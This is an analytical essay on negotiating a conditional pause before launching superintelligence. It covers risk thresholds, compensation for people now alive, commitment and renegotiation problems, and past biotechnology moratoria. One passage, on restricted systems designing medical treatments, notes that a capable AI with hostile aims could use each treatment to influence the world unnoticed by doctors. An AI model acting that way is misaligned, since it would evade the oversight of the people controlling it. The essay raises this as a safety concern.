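A neutral judge would remove some of these problems. The AI Futures Project proposes several independent assessors for that reason, but warns that companies will press them to find little risk and that few institutions withstand such pressure. A hostile government could also use the system to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a rule that limits every company's computing power equally. The two moral camps might each appoint some of the assessors, but the camps would then have to agree on what to do when the assessors disagree, since averaging risk estimates of 2% and 50% would not give a reliable measure of the risk.

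What happens when evidence is missing matters as much as who judges the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed American framework under which a government centre would have to evaluate new models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline, so the requirement would bind only as far as the centre had the staff and tools to keep up. Definitions are another weak point. Four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, American officials had still not settled which incidents counted as "critical".

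*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments now build the capacity to regulate AI and use it only if the need becomes clear. This fits a conditional pause well, because people who think the danger is small give up little by paying for inspectors. The paper does not specify what to do if the need never becomes clear.

Anthropic has already run into that difficulty. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risks. The company's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. A large laboratory trial did not settle the question, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

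When the evidence is ambiguous, the outcome depends on the default. Launching unless somebody proves danger favours people who want speed, while waiting until somebody proves safety favours longtermists. A deal that sets a threshold but no default therefore settles only part of the moral dispute.

The parties might also have honest reasons to change the threshold later. The 9.8% and 0.45% figures assume that research keeps cutting the risk by a fifth every year. In the scenario with the early burst, research eventually cuts the risk by only 2% a year, and a threshold fixed at 0.45% would delay the launch for about 150 years. Even longtermists who followed Binder's rule would want to launch after about 33 years.

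The deal could include the formula for the threshold instead of a fixed number, but a company could then win permission to launch earlier by neglecting safety research. This is because slower safety progress raises the threshold under the person-affecting formula. It would be safer to fix the number and allow changes only if both sides agree, though either side could then demand something in return for agreeing.

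A final date, like Gan's deadline, would protect the impatient if the evidence never became clear. However, the choice of date depends on the disputed risk. In the example, people now alive would accept a wait of at most 7.7 years, but they would accept up to 29 years if the risk today were 50%. The optimist and the pessimist could agree on a threshold without agreeing on today's risk, but they would have to argue about that risk to choose a final date.

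## What besides the pace could each side concede?

Once a pause passes 3.2 years, making it longer helps longtermists and hurts people now alive, so a bargain about the launch date alone can't benefit both sides. Adding other issues can, if each side gives up something it values less than the other does. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) uses the term for trades that depend on the parties having different moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to help the world's poor. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat. Paul thinks animals don't matter morally, but he considers the extra money for the poor well worth a small inconvenience. Victoria roughly doubles what she achieves for animals at a modest cost.

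Ord also considers two people who could achieve more by working together on one project, though each would rather work alone than join the other's. They could take turns if the choice came up every week, but if it comes up only once, they can flip a coin, or the one whose project they choose can give money to a charity the other prefers. In the case he describes, the payment is usually better for both than a coin flip. A launch happens only once, so the two sides can't take turns, and a lottery over launch dates is never better for both than some fixed date. Payments are therefore the remaining option.

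Ordinary payments may not be enough when one side has 1,400 years per person at stake. The more promising trades change how much people lose by waiting a year, or how much safety that year adds.

### Medicine that makes waiting less deadly

In the running example, halving the pre-launch death rate of people now alive would move their preferred delay from 3.2 to 6.2 years. The next table shows how smaller improvements would affect the Nash solution, assuming an immediate launch if talks fail. The calculations in this section are new and use the example's assumptions.

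| Cut in death rate during the wait | Delay people now alive prefer | Agreed delay | Expected years for people now alive | Humanity's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 years | 4.2 years | 1,166 | 91.8% |
| 10% | 3.6 years | 4.8 years | 1,175 | 92.7% |
| 25% | 4.4 years | 5.8 years | 1,193 | 93.9% |
| 50% | 6.2 years | 7.9 years | 1,232 | 95.8% |

Both sides gain from better medicine. Longtermists who funded it would get a safer launch in return, even if they cared nothing for the patients it saved. A large enough improvement could even get them the full 17-year wait. If the death rate immediately fell by 55%, people now alive could expect as many years of life from a launch in year 17 as from the 4.2-year deal without new medicine. At the more realistic death rate of 0.9% a year, a 27% cut would make a 17-year wait as good for them as the 9.6-year deal.

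Getting the medicine in time would be difficult. Heart disease, strokes and cancer together cause about half of the world's deaths, so halving the death rate would be like ending all three. Bostrom warns that even after clinical trials, new treatments would take more time to reach enough people to matter globally. In the example, people now alive would still want to launch after 3.2 years unless a treatment that halved the death rate arrived within about four and a half years. With the 0.9% death rate, they would wait for it if it came within about nine years.

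Bostrom adds that a big enough breakthrough can lengthen the best delay as soon as people can foresee it. If everyone knew that death rates would fall by 90% in five years, people now alive would choose a delay of 14.5 years, close to the longtermists' 17.

Nobody knows how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence. A reader of the LessWrong edition complained that Bostrom had modelled safety progress in detail but never estimated this probability, although it could change his conclusions. Bostrom replied, apologising for not giving any numbers. He thinks progress in longevity medicine has been slow and that expensive treatments would struggle to have a global effect. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which he counts as another reason to pause late rather than early.

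Some people might not want this kind of compensation. Another reader pointed out that societies give almost no priority to extreme longevity, and that many people regard it as a neurotic wish of the very rich. But people who don't want centuries of extra life also lose less from a delay, and cures for ordinary diseases would still appeal to them.

### Medical exemptions and early access

A pause could exempt medical AI and other narrow systems, which do one kind of task. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that such systems can do valuable science, although they have not yet visibly lowered the world's death rate. One of Bostrom's readers argued that people need not choose between building superintelligence and going without ambitious new technology, because they could have many of the benefits without building autonomous, general systems. Bostrom allows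 in his paper that specialised AI might produce an anti-ageing breakthrough.

An exemption would require the cautious side to give up some safety. Companies could relabel general research as medical, and some systems that help design medicines could also help design weapons. Bostrom worries that a similar loophole for national security could push AI work into the military sector. In the example, a 10% cut in deaths during a 4.2-year wait is worth about 12 expected years to each person now alive. One extra percentage point of catastrophe probability would cancel that gain, so even people who care only about those now alive should want a narrow exemption with inspections.

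The medical exemption could also conflict with other parts of a deal. Gan's plan for capping risk would cut off all customers for 30 months, including hospitals and drug companies. The AI Futures Project's compute floors fit better with the exemption because they reserve 70% of computing power for outside customers.

Most people who are dying now would not live to see the results. Someone with a life expectancy of two years has a 39% chance of dying within a year, if the death rate is constant, as the example assumes. Early access would let such patients take experimental treatments before the usual trials end. Doctors in many countries can already request unapproved drugs for patients with no other option, and a deal could extend this to treatments that AI systems design.

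Nobody can launch superintelligence for a few patients alone, but researchers might have a capable system work on treatments for those who lose most from delay while keeping it under tight restrictions, as they do during the final pause in Bostrom's model. There is no evidence yet that this would save those patients. It would probably take little computing power, but it could greatly reduce safety. If the system had hostile aims, each treatment would give it a way to affect the outside world, and doctors might not understand the treatment well enough to notice.

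### Sharing the income from AI

Bostrom assumes that everyone would receive the long life that superintelligence makes possible. One reader doubted this because high prices, national rivalry or capture by the rich might limit the benefits to a few. If only 3,000 billionaires gained 1,400 years of life each, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours.

In the model, someone who expects to be left out of the benefits gains nothing from a launch and would never want one. If one person in ten received the long life and the rest stayed at 40 years, people now alive as a group would choose a delay of 4.2 years instead of 3.2. If one in a hundred received it, they would choose 9.2 years. A promise to share the benefits after launch could therefore be very valuable to poor people, but it would also make them want an earlier launch.

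Sharing income during the pause should have the opposite effect, because it gives people less reason to escape their present lives. With a 3% discount rate, someone who expected life after launch to be twice as good as now would wait 1.5 years, while someone who expected it to be ten times as good would wait less than four months. Money can also reach old people much sooner than a new drug can. The companies and their investors would pay for this, and a pause on new systems would leave them less income to share.

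### Can compensation reach people who die during the delay?

Cash cannot give a dying person the centuries she might have had, but she could spend it before she dies or leave it to her family. A government could also pay everyone in advance for the risk of dying during the wait, much as employers pay more for dangerous work. That makes more sense for people who are unlikely to die soon than for a patient who knows she will.

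Preservation is the only offer that might give people who die during the wait a chance at the life they missed. It uses cold or chemicals to protect the body, or only the brain, soon after death, in the hope that future medicine can revive the person. Nobody has ever revived a preserved person. In a survey by advocates of brain preservation, neuroscientists gave a median estimate of 40% for the chance that a well-preserved brain keeps its long-term memories. Doctors typically gave a 25% chance that medicine could ever revive such a patient. These opinions assume the procedure is done well, and many people die in circumstances that would make that difficult.

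If everyone who died during the wait were preserved and had a 25% chance of revival after a successful launch, the preferred delay in the example would rise from 3.2 years to about 4.5. If only one in a hundred were preserved, it would rise by about four days. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that existing methods have preserved people successfully for decades, but hardly anyone uses them, and he calls the social obstacles formidable. Cost would be another obstacle, since preserving the 62 million people who die in a year would cost $620 billion at a hypothetical $10,000 each.

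Preservation would also move dying people toward the longtermist side. Someone in storage loses little from a longer delay as long as the storage lasts, so she would want the safest possible launch.

People also dispute whether the cautious side owes anyone compensation. One of Bostrom's readers argued that forcibly delaying a cure harms patients, just as holding a gun to a surgeon's head would. Another replied that a delay only withholds a benefit, and that nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before discovering a cure. But compensation can be part of a deal even if nobody owes it, because it gives people now alive a reason to agree. The side favoring speed could face a similar claim, since a launch endangers people who never accepted the risk, and nobody could compensate them if it killed everyone.

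### What the cautious side could ask for

Larger safety budgets may be the easiest concession. Suppose more money and computing power raised the yearly cut in risk from 20% to 30%. People now alive would still want to launch after 3.2 years, but at a 6.4% risk instead of 9.8%, and they would gain about 44 expected years. Longtermists would want to launch after 12 years instead of 17. This would narrow the gap between them from 13.8 years to about nine without asking anyone to wait longer. The cost would fall mainly on the companies and customers who would otherwise use the chips. Nobody knows whether a bigger budget would speed up the research this much, because skilled people may be scarcer than money.

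People now alive should also lose little from independent evaluation, and evaluators might tell them that an early launch was safe. The power to stop development and verify that others have stopped is a more serious concession. It could lead to a permanent ban, and Bostrom warns that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could also push the world towards totalitarianism. In the example, if this power raised the chance of a permanent ban by four percentage points, people now alive would lose everything they gain from the 4.2-year deal. Longtermists who follow Binder's rule would also lose from a ban, but it would take a rise of about 13 percentage points to cancel their gain. The power to stop is therefore easier to accept if it expires unless governments renew it.

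The cautious side might also ask for a right to extend the pause until the risk fell to the agreed level. Suppose that after 4.2 years the evaluators found a 15% risk instead of the expected 7.8%. People now alive would want to wait about 1.9 more years, until the risk fell to 9.8%. Reaching 7.8% would take 2.9 years, only about a year longer, so they would lose little by granting this right.

If the right to extend were unlimited, longtermists would want to keep using it until year 17 whatever the evidence showed. Bostrom also warns that people who feel the downsides of acting today much more strongly than later ones may decide "not today" each time the date comes round. The deal would therefore need to state the grounds for an extension and limit how long each one could last.

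### Would either side believe the other?

Ord distinguishes two kinds of trust. Factual trust is confidence that the other party is doing what it promised. Receipts, inspections and deposits that a party loses if it breaks the deal can help. Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other party would not have done the same thing anyway. Paul might have given up meat without Victoria's money, and even he may not know whether he would have.

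The second problem is severe for AI because governments already fund medical research and AI companies already do safety research, so either could present its existing plans as a concession. An agreed baseline, such as last year's spending, would make this harder but would not show what they would have spent later without the deal. Payments can also encourage bad behaviour. Ord imagines someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop, and a company might similarly threaten a reckless launch to get a better offer.

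Ord also points out that under most forms of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, people should break a deal if nobody could enforce it and their reputation would not suffer. People who hold that breaking promises is wrong in itself are easier to trust. Many longtermists are consequentialists, so they have a particular reason to offer enforceable promises.

### What writers on each side have said they would accept

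Bostrom doesn't fully endorse the person-affecting view, but he has said more about concessions than most writers who take up that side. He calls it "relatively attractive" for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions. If American and Chinese projects were level, he thinks they might agree to suspend large training runs for a finite period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. He says that allowing deployment only after a system meets safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, though the standards would be hard to write. In the forum discussion he went further, writing that if people could somehow become individually and collectively safe, the person-affecting perspective would favour a "much slower and more risk-averse pace".

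A reader who defended acceleration there admitted that his case depended largely on the risk being low. He still promised to fight regulations that would delay medical progress, and said he would reject the longtermist argument even if the risk were higher. In a separate online discussion, an opponent of long pauses was open to a one-year pause but not yet convinced that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

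On the cautious side, Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban with no end date, which would also cover research on better algorithms. Some of Bostrom's critics were more flexible. One said that a global pause should end when there was a worldwide consensus either that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. The second condition is a real concession, because it would allow the pause to end without agreement that AI was safe. Others proposed investing in life extension, cryonics or greater human intelligence during a pause. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would lengthen the delay that is best for people now alive, so the two sides already want some of the same things.

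Another reader calculated that if people now alive gave up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations, the best launch date in Bostrom's model would move from eight months away to 11 years away, assuming a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year. In the running example, where the risk falls faster, the same sacrifice would move the date from 3.2 years away to about 11 and raise humanity's chance of success to 97%. Each person would lose about 117 expected years, and the old would bear far more of the loss than the young.

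## Would the agreement hold as people die and others are born?

An agreement on a launch date could fail during the wait. The parties may come to want a different date. Some of them will die, and people who were not party to the agreement will be born. One side may also get what it wanted from the deal and then find that it can do better by reopening the deal.

### Does the best date keep moving away?

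One reader of the LessWrong edition of Bostrom's paper thought his model led to an infinite regress. If the optimal delay is three years when calculated today, it would still be three years when recalculated next year, because the model counts only people alive at the time, and they would still have 40 years left on average. The launch would therefore be postponed forever.

In the running example this doesn't happen. After one year, research has cut the risk from 20% to 16%, and the model's optimal remaining wait is 2.2 years. After two years it is 1.2 years, and after 3.2 years it is zero. The 9.8% launch threshold depends on death rates and the speed of research, which don't change over time, so every rerun gives the same launch date. The longtermist's 17 years is stable for the same reason. All figures for the example are new calculations.

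The launch could be postponed again and again if safety research stalled while everyone still expected it to succeed. If the risk were still 20% at every yearly review, and researchers still promised to cut it by a fifth a year, the best wait under the model would be 3.2 years each time. Sensible people would eventually expect slower progress. Once they expected the risk to fall by less than about 9% a year, launching at once, at the full 20% risk, would be best for people now alive under the model, while longtermists would still want to wait about 30 years. A stall could therefore end the agreement quite suddenly.

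Better medicine would also delay the best launch date. If the death rate halved during the first three years, that date would move from 3.2 years away to 6.2, and a second halving would move it to 9.5. It would keep receding forever only if death rates kept falling by about 15% a year or more. Anyone who then declined to launch would do so because they no longer needed superintelligence to live long. Bostrom adds that even if people stopped dying, launching eventually might still be best for them, provided that life afterwards would be much better, they were somewhat impatient and safety kept improving.

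### Putting it off until tomorrow

A more troubling kind of delay comes from hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to care far more about a short delay now than about an equally long delay later. Bostrom gives the example of someone who resolves to swim and then balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be around 50% a minute to explain this. People could balk at the launch in the same way each time its date arrived.

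How long people keep postponing depends on how often they decide whether to launch. Suppose people in the example treat a danger they face today as twice as bad as the same danger at the next decision. If they decide once a year, they will keep postponing until about year ten, when the risk is 2%. If they can postpone one day at a time, they will do so for about 36 years, twice as long as the longtermists want. They lose very little by waiting one more day, so even a tiny remaining danger is enough to justify it.

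People who decide each year whether to launch eventually do, because the risk keeps falling. In the scenario where progress slows after an early burst, yearly decisions would delay the launch for about 69 years, although the same people would have planned a pause of 1.3 years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes this general problem, in which a series of decisions serves a person's lasting concerns very badly.

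### When the young always decide

Bostrom points out that the launch could keep being postponed even if nobody was inconsistent. The people who control it may always be those who are neither very old nor very sick. They prefer to wait for decades, and by then a new group of the same age has replaced them and has its own reasons to wait.

To test this, the next table uses the same death rates by age as before, 0.1% a year at age 30 and doubling every eight years. The middle column gives the launch date that people of each age would choose today for themselves, knowing they will grow older. The last column gives the launch date if people of that age always made the decision.

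| Age of the people who decide | Delay they would choose today | Delay if people of that age always decide |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 or 17 years | Never |
| 30 | 13.1 years | 22.7 years |
| 40 | 10.0 years | 14.8 years |
| 50 | 7.0 years | 10.0 years |
| 60 | 4.3 years | 5.9 years |

For most ages, each new group would postpone the launch, but by less each time. When year 13 arrives, the new 30-year-olds want about five more years. Their successors want about two more, and the dates converge on year 22.7. A body of 20-year-olds would never launch, because Bostrom sets the death rate after launch at that of healthy people in their early twenties. They already have that death rate, so the launch would only protect them from the ageing that their successors will have to face. This result leaves out any improvement in the quality of life, which would give even the young a reason to launch.

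Members of governments and company boards are usually older than this, which limits the problem. Bostrom also thinks competition would probably prevent endless procrastination if several actors could launch. He worries more about a single dominant actor, or an international body with wide discretion over timing. That is awkward for the agreement, because stopping anyone from launching early may require a body with that much control.

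### Can a group keep to a plan?

A group can change its plans even when none of its members has changed their mind. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a couple who make decisions by adding up their enjoyment. Constantine values each day half as much as the day before it, and Patience values it 80% as much. If they can each have 10 units of enjoyment today or 15 tomorrow, they choose today, because the totals are 20 and 19.5. If both options are a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. When tomorrow comes, they will take the 10 instead. Constantine cares little about distant days, so plans for those days mostly reflect Patience's wishes, but his wishes count for much more as the days get closer.

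Jackson and Yariv prove that this is general. If members discount the future at different rates, any way of combining their preferences that respects unanimous wishes and doesn't simply follow one member will be inconsistent over time. They conclude that groups will reverse their decisions unless they have some way to commit to them. In a laboratory experiment, they had people choose on behalf of others with different discount rates. Three-quarters of the choosers favoured the present in the way the couple does, and fewer than 2% were consistent.

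Differences in life expectancy can cause differences in patience. Jackson and Yariv cite an estimate, based on Canadian couples, that the wife of a 65-year-old man has a remaining life expectancy about 50% longer than his. Old and young people differ much more than that over superintelligence, so one might expect a plan to launch it to fail in the same way.

The agreement need not break down. Millner and Heal (2016) argue in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that the proof of inconsistency assumes the group gives its members the same relative weights whenever it decides. A group can be consistent if the weight of its impatient members shrinks over time at the right rate, as though everyone were still judging the plan from the day they made it. Deaths shift the weights this way automatically, because the people most likely to die soon are the most impatient for a launch. If nobody were born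 and each survivor counted equally, the people left in year five would choose the same launch date that the whole group chose at the start.

Births prevent this by keeping the population young. At a realistic death rate, which rises to about 0.9% a year as today's population ages, the best delay was 7.7 years. The people alive in year 7.7 would include roughly a billion born since the decision, and their average death rate would still be near today's 0.76%. They would want to wait about ten months longer, until year 8.5. This modest extension would happen only once, because by year 8.5 the risk would also have fallen below the younger population's threshold.

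Whether the newcomers should be able to change the date is a harder question. On a narrow person-affecting view, they did not count when the parties made the deal, but they do now. Someone who applies this view in year eight therefore reaches a different answer than in year zero, even though the principle is the same. Millner and Heal suggest that fixed weights are often a poor model of choices within one group but may describe choices between generations better. If so, inconsistency may be hard to avoid when one generation sets a date for the next.

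Voting theory gives another reason to keep the issue simple. Jackson and Yariv show that majority votes on plans over time can cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, unless the choice of plans is severely limited. A vote on the launch date alone avoids this, but a yearly vote on a package of launch date, medical spending and safety budgets might not.

### Why each side would want to reopen the deal

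The 4.2-year deal in the example has a weakness even if no one's preferences change. People now alive prefer to wait 3.2 years and agreed to the extra year in return for safety from a worse outcome. After 3.2 years, they have waited as long as they wanted, and those still alive can expect 1,263 years if they launch then and about 1,259 if they keep their promise.

If the parties bargained afresh every year, with immediate launch as the fallback, the agreed launch date would gradually move earlier, from 4.2 years at the start to 3.9 if they renegotiated after one year, 3.6 after two and about 3.3 after three. Longtermists who foresaw this would pay nothing for the extra year. They would have no reason to fund medicine now in exchange for a later launch that the other side could refuse once the medicine existed.

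Millner and Heal illustrate the unfairness of starting afresh with twins who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives equal shares to Ada, who is impatient, and Bertha, who is patient. Ten years later Ada has spent much more of hers. A planner who again gave the sisters equal weight would have reason to transfer some of Bertha's savings to Ada, even though anyone could have predicted this outcome. A yearly renegotiation over the launch date would similarly favour whichever side had received its benefits first.

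The temptation to launch early is small in this case. By keeping the promise, each living person gives up about 3.5 expected years, less than 0.3% of her total, so a modest penalty might be enough. The 8.2-year deal, which assumed a lottery as the fallback, would need much stronger enforcement, because in year 3.2 each survivor would lose about 62 expected years by honouring it.

If a launch needs the cautious side's consent, the deal fails through delay instead. Longtermists who agreed to 4.2 years will still think 17 is best when the agreed date arrives. By refusing consent until year 17, they would raise humanity's chance of success from 92.2% to 98.3%, as seen from year 4.2, but people now alive would each lose about 268 expected years. Hardly any penalty for breaking the deal would matter to a longtermist as much as six percentage points of humanity's survival. So without a binding commitment,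 the launch will tend to come at 3.2 years or at 17, depending on who controls it, rather than at the compromise date.

### Ways to bind the parties

A deal can bind its parties through its default, its voting rules, outside enforcement or a test that nobody votes on.

| Remedy | What it binds | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause, which ends the pause on a set date unless someone renews it | People who would extend the pause out of habit or fear | The pause lapses while the risk is still high, or renewal becomes routine |
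| Supermajority to extend | A bare majority that wants more delay | A minority ends a pause that most people still need |
| Treaty | Governments that want to launch early | Countries leave or cheat, or the treaty outlasts its purpose |
| Automatic trigger, which ends the pause when the risk reaches an agreed level | Both sides, and whoever succeeds them | Progress slows and the trigger never comes, or someone manipulates the measurement |

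A sunset clause addresses a longtermist veto because launching after the set date needs no one's consent. It doesn't stop anyone from launching earlier. Its effect also depends on how hard renewal is. The American ban on many semi-automatic rifles had a ten-year limit and lapsed in 2004 when Congress did not renew it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a 25-year term, but its members made it permanent in 1995.

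Raising the share of votes needed for an extension makes a permanent pause less likely. The next table covers a hypothetical case in which everyone alive votes each year on whether to extend the pause, cares only about their own lifespan and accepts the example's forecasts. The table uses rough figures for the world's age distribution.

| Share needed to extend | Age of the deciding voter | When an extension first fails |
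|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 31 | After about 21 years |
| Two-thirds | 44 | After about 13 years |
| Three-quarters | 50 | After about 10 years |
| 90% | 65 | After about 4 years |

A single majority vote on a date gave about 13 years. Holding the same vote every year adds about eight more, again because the voters never get older on average. The opposite rule, requiring two-thirds to approve a launch, makes 20-year-olds the deciding voters and might prevent a launch forever. Häggström's demand for broad consent is therefore much safer if met by a single vote on a date or a threshold than by a vote repeated every year. No world electorate exists, and a council of governments would vote for other reasons too.

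Long gaps between votes would also limit procrastination, at the cost that a bad decision lasts longer.

Treaties are the only remedy in the table that could stop a rival country from launching early, but they usually let members leave. A country can withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. Under a similar clause, a pause could collapse in year 3.2, when the first government decided it had waited long enough. Stricter exit terms would reduce this danger but also make the pause harder to end if it became a mistake.

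An automatic trigger would leave less to renegotiate, but it could take a long time to be met. If progress came in an early burst and then slowed, the risk would take about eight years to fall to 7.8%, the level that matches the 4.2-year deal, and about 52 years to fall to 3.2%, the level that matches the 8.2-year deal. Any final date set as a backstop would raise the same questions about extension. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limits avoid later revision in theory, but only for a single regulator whose values stay the same.

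### Which failure is worse, a permanent ban or an early launch?

Bostrom fears that a brief pause could become a permanent ban, or continue indefinitely without anyone deciding that it should. He thinks this is least likely if a leading company pauses alone, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last too long, especially if it came from a popular movement that stigmatised superintelligence rather than from officials acting for practical reasons. He thinks the risk is greatest with a tightly enforced global ban, because development could not continue anywhere.

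A reader of the LessWrong edition doubted that this was likely. He tentatively thought that totalitarian governments and similar obstacles would collapse before very long, and that civilisation would rebuild after a catastrophe, so a pure longtermist had no need to hurry. If he is right, nearly every ban will eventually end.

That would reassure longtermists much more than people with person-affecting views. Suppose a ban in the example lasted 100 years and ended with a safe launch. Humanity's chance of success would be 90.5%, only slightly below the 91.8% under the 4.2-year deal. People now alive could expect about 150 years of life in the example, instead of 1,166. In reality they could expect not much more than 40, because hardly any of them would live to see the launch, so for them a century-long ban is almost the same as a permanent one.

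A truly permanent ban is far worse for people now alive than a pause that collapses early. If the 4.2-year pause broke down after one year and somebody launched at a 16% risk, each living person would lose about 18 expected years. Under a permanent ban, each would lose about 1,126, more than 60 times as much. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* counts a permanent ban as complete failure, so longtermists who accept that model would also find the ban worse, by a factor of about 12. On these figures, a stricter rule that made an early collapse ten percentage points less likely would not be worthwhile for longtermists if it also made a permanent ban one point more likely. For people now alive, it would not be worthwhile if it made a permanent ban more than about a sixth of a point more likely.

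These ratios probably understate the harm of a collapse, because they leave out the compute overhang. They also depend on how bad a world without superintelligence would be. A longtermist who rated such a world 90% as good as certain success would lose less than two points from a permanent ban and almost eight from the early collapse. She would accept a rule that risked a permanent ban to prevent a collapse, and reject a sunset clause that people now alive might regard as their most important protection.

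## How have time-limited moratoria in biotechnology ended?

Since 1974, biologists and governments have halted research several times because they thought it too dangerous to continue. These halts give some evidence on whether a pause tends to collapse early or outlast its purpose. There have been only a few, and none was as ambitious as a worldwide pause on AI would be, but most had a stated end.

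### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried about putting tumour virus genes into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg discussed the problem with seven colleagues at MIT. That July Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published an open letter with 11 signatures asking scientists everywhere to defer certain experiments. These would have used animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, according to Time's *Doomsday*. The letter set no end date. Instead, the deferral would last until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards and there was "some resolution of the outstanding questions".

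The pause lasted seven or 23 months from the letter, depending on whether one counts the promised international conference or the binding guidelines that followed as its end. The conference met at Asilomar, California, on 24–27 February 1975, and the scientists there agreed that most of the work could go ahead under suitable containment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, published binding guidelines for its grant-holders in June 1976. *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) dates the moratorium from 1974 to 1976.

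During the pause, researchers ranked experiments by hazard and matched each level to a type of laboratory. They also developed biological containment, the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss at the University of Alabama spent much of the pause breeding such a strain. The NIH guidelines, which followed the Asilomar model, lasted far longer than the pause. The agency did not publish a draft to replace them until August 2026, in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

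Many scientists protested against the moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. However, nobody could check compliance everywhere. At about this time the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme inside apparently civilian institutes, which later engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics. The first known breach in America came after the pause, when a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene admitted in 1977 that it had used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified.

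### The 60-day pause on bird flu

By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. That December the American government asked *Nature* and *Science* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. On 20 January 2012 the two teams and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Flu researchers pause for thought*, 2012). According to Zoler, 40 researchers pledged to pause.

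The 60 days ran out in March, but the researchers extended the pause so that governments could review laboratory safety. They ended it on 23 January 2013, after just over a year. The previous October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) had argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that the conditions for restarting "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". The January letter, as quoted in CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*, used nearly the same words. By the researchers' own account, then, little had changed in three months, and they had stopped waiting for the remaining countries.

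The reviews also disagreed about the safety level the work required. A Dutch commission thought Fouchier's original laboratory, a reinforced version of the second-highest level, was still adequate. Canada's public health agency required the highest level for viruses that could spread efficiently between people. The United States had not finished its funding rules when the pause ended, so Kawaoka had to wait for them, while Fouchier told reporters he would restart within weeks using money from elsewhere. The pause also did not keep the dangerous information secret, because the details of the ferret studies came out in June 2012, halfway through the pause, according to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*.

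### Two American halts on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen to make it more harmful or more contagious, often to learn how it might evolve in nature. On 17 October 2014 the American government stopped new funding for some of this work, mainly on flu and two coronaviruses, until it had adopted a new policy, without setting an end date. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause 38 months later, on 19 December 2017, when the health department published a framework for reviewing such projects one by one.

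NIH kept assessing and funding some gain-of-function experiments throughout the US funding moratorium, its director Francis Collins said in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. He added that the new policy was not a significant shift. After three years of deliberation, some old questions remained open, including how to publish the results responsibly.

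The second halt began with an executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, signed on 5 May 2025. It provided for suspending federally funded work "at least until" officials completed a new policy, which they had 120 days to write. A stricter policy had been ready since 2024. Universities had prepared for it, and it was due to take effect on 6 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order directed officials to revise or replace it.

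The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order. Projects still stay on hold until funding agencies issue guidance and set up a single independent review body. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives agencies up to 120 days to issue the guidance. If they meet that deadline and the review body is ready, the suspension will end by mid-November, about 18 months after the order, but only for projects that reviewers judge to fall short of dangerous gain-of-function research. Research that meets the definition is now permanently barred from federal funding.

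Privately funded work remains largely outside the rules. The 2025 order called for a strategy within 180 days to govern it, but the 2026 policy leaves further controls to a working group and acknowledges that stopping all such research would take new legislation. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

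### Edited embryos and modified crops

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA so that its descendants would inherit the change. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to try this in patients before the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

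In March 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and 16 others, including Paul Berg, published *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* in *Nature*. They asked governments to promise not to allow any clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave notice, consulted others and had broad support at home. No treaty followed. The five years would have ended in 2024, and in May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a new ten-year moratorium.

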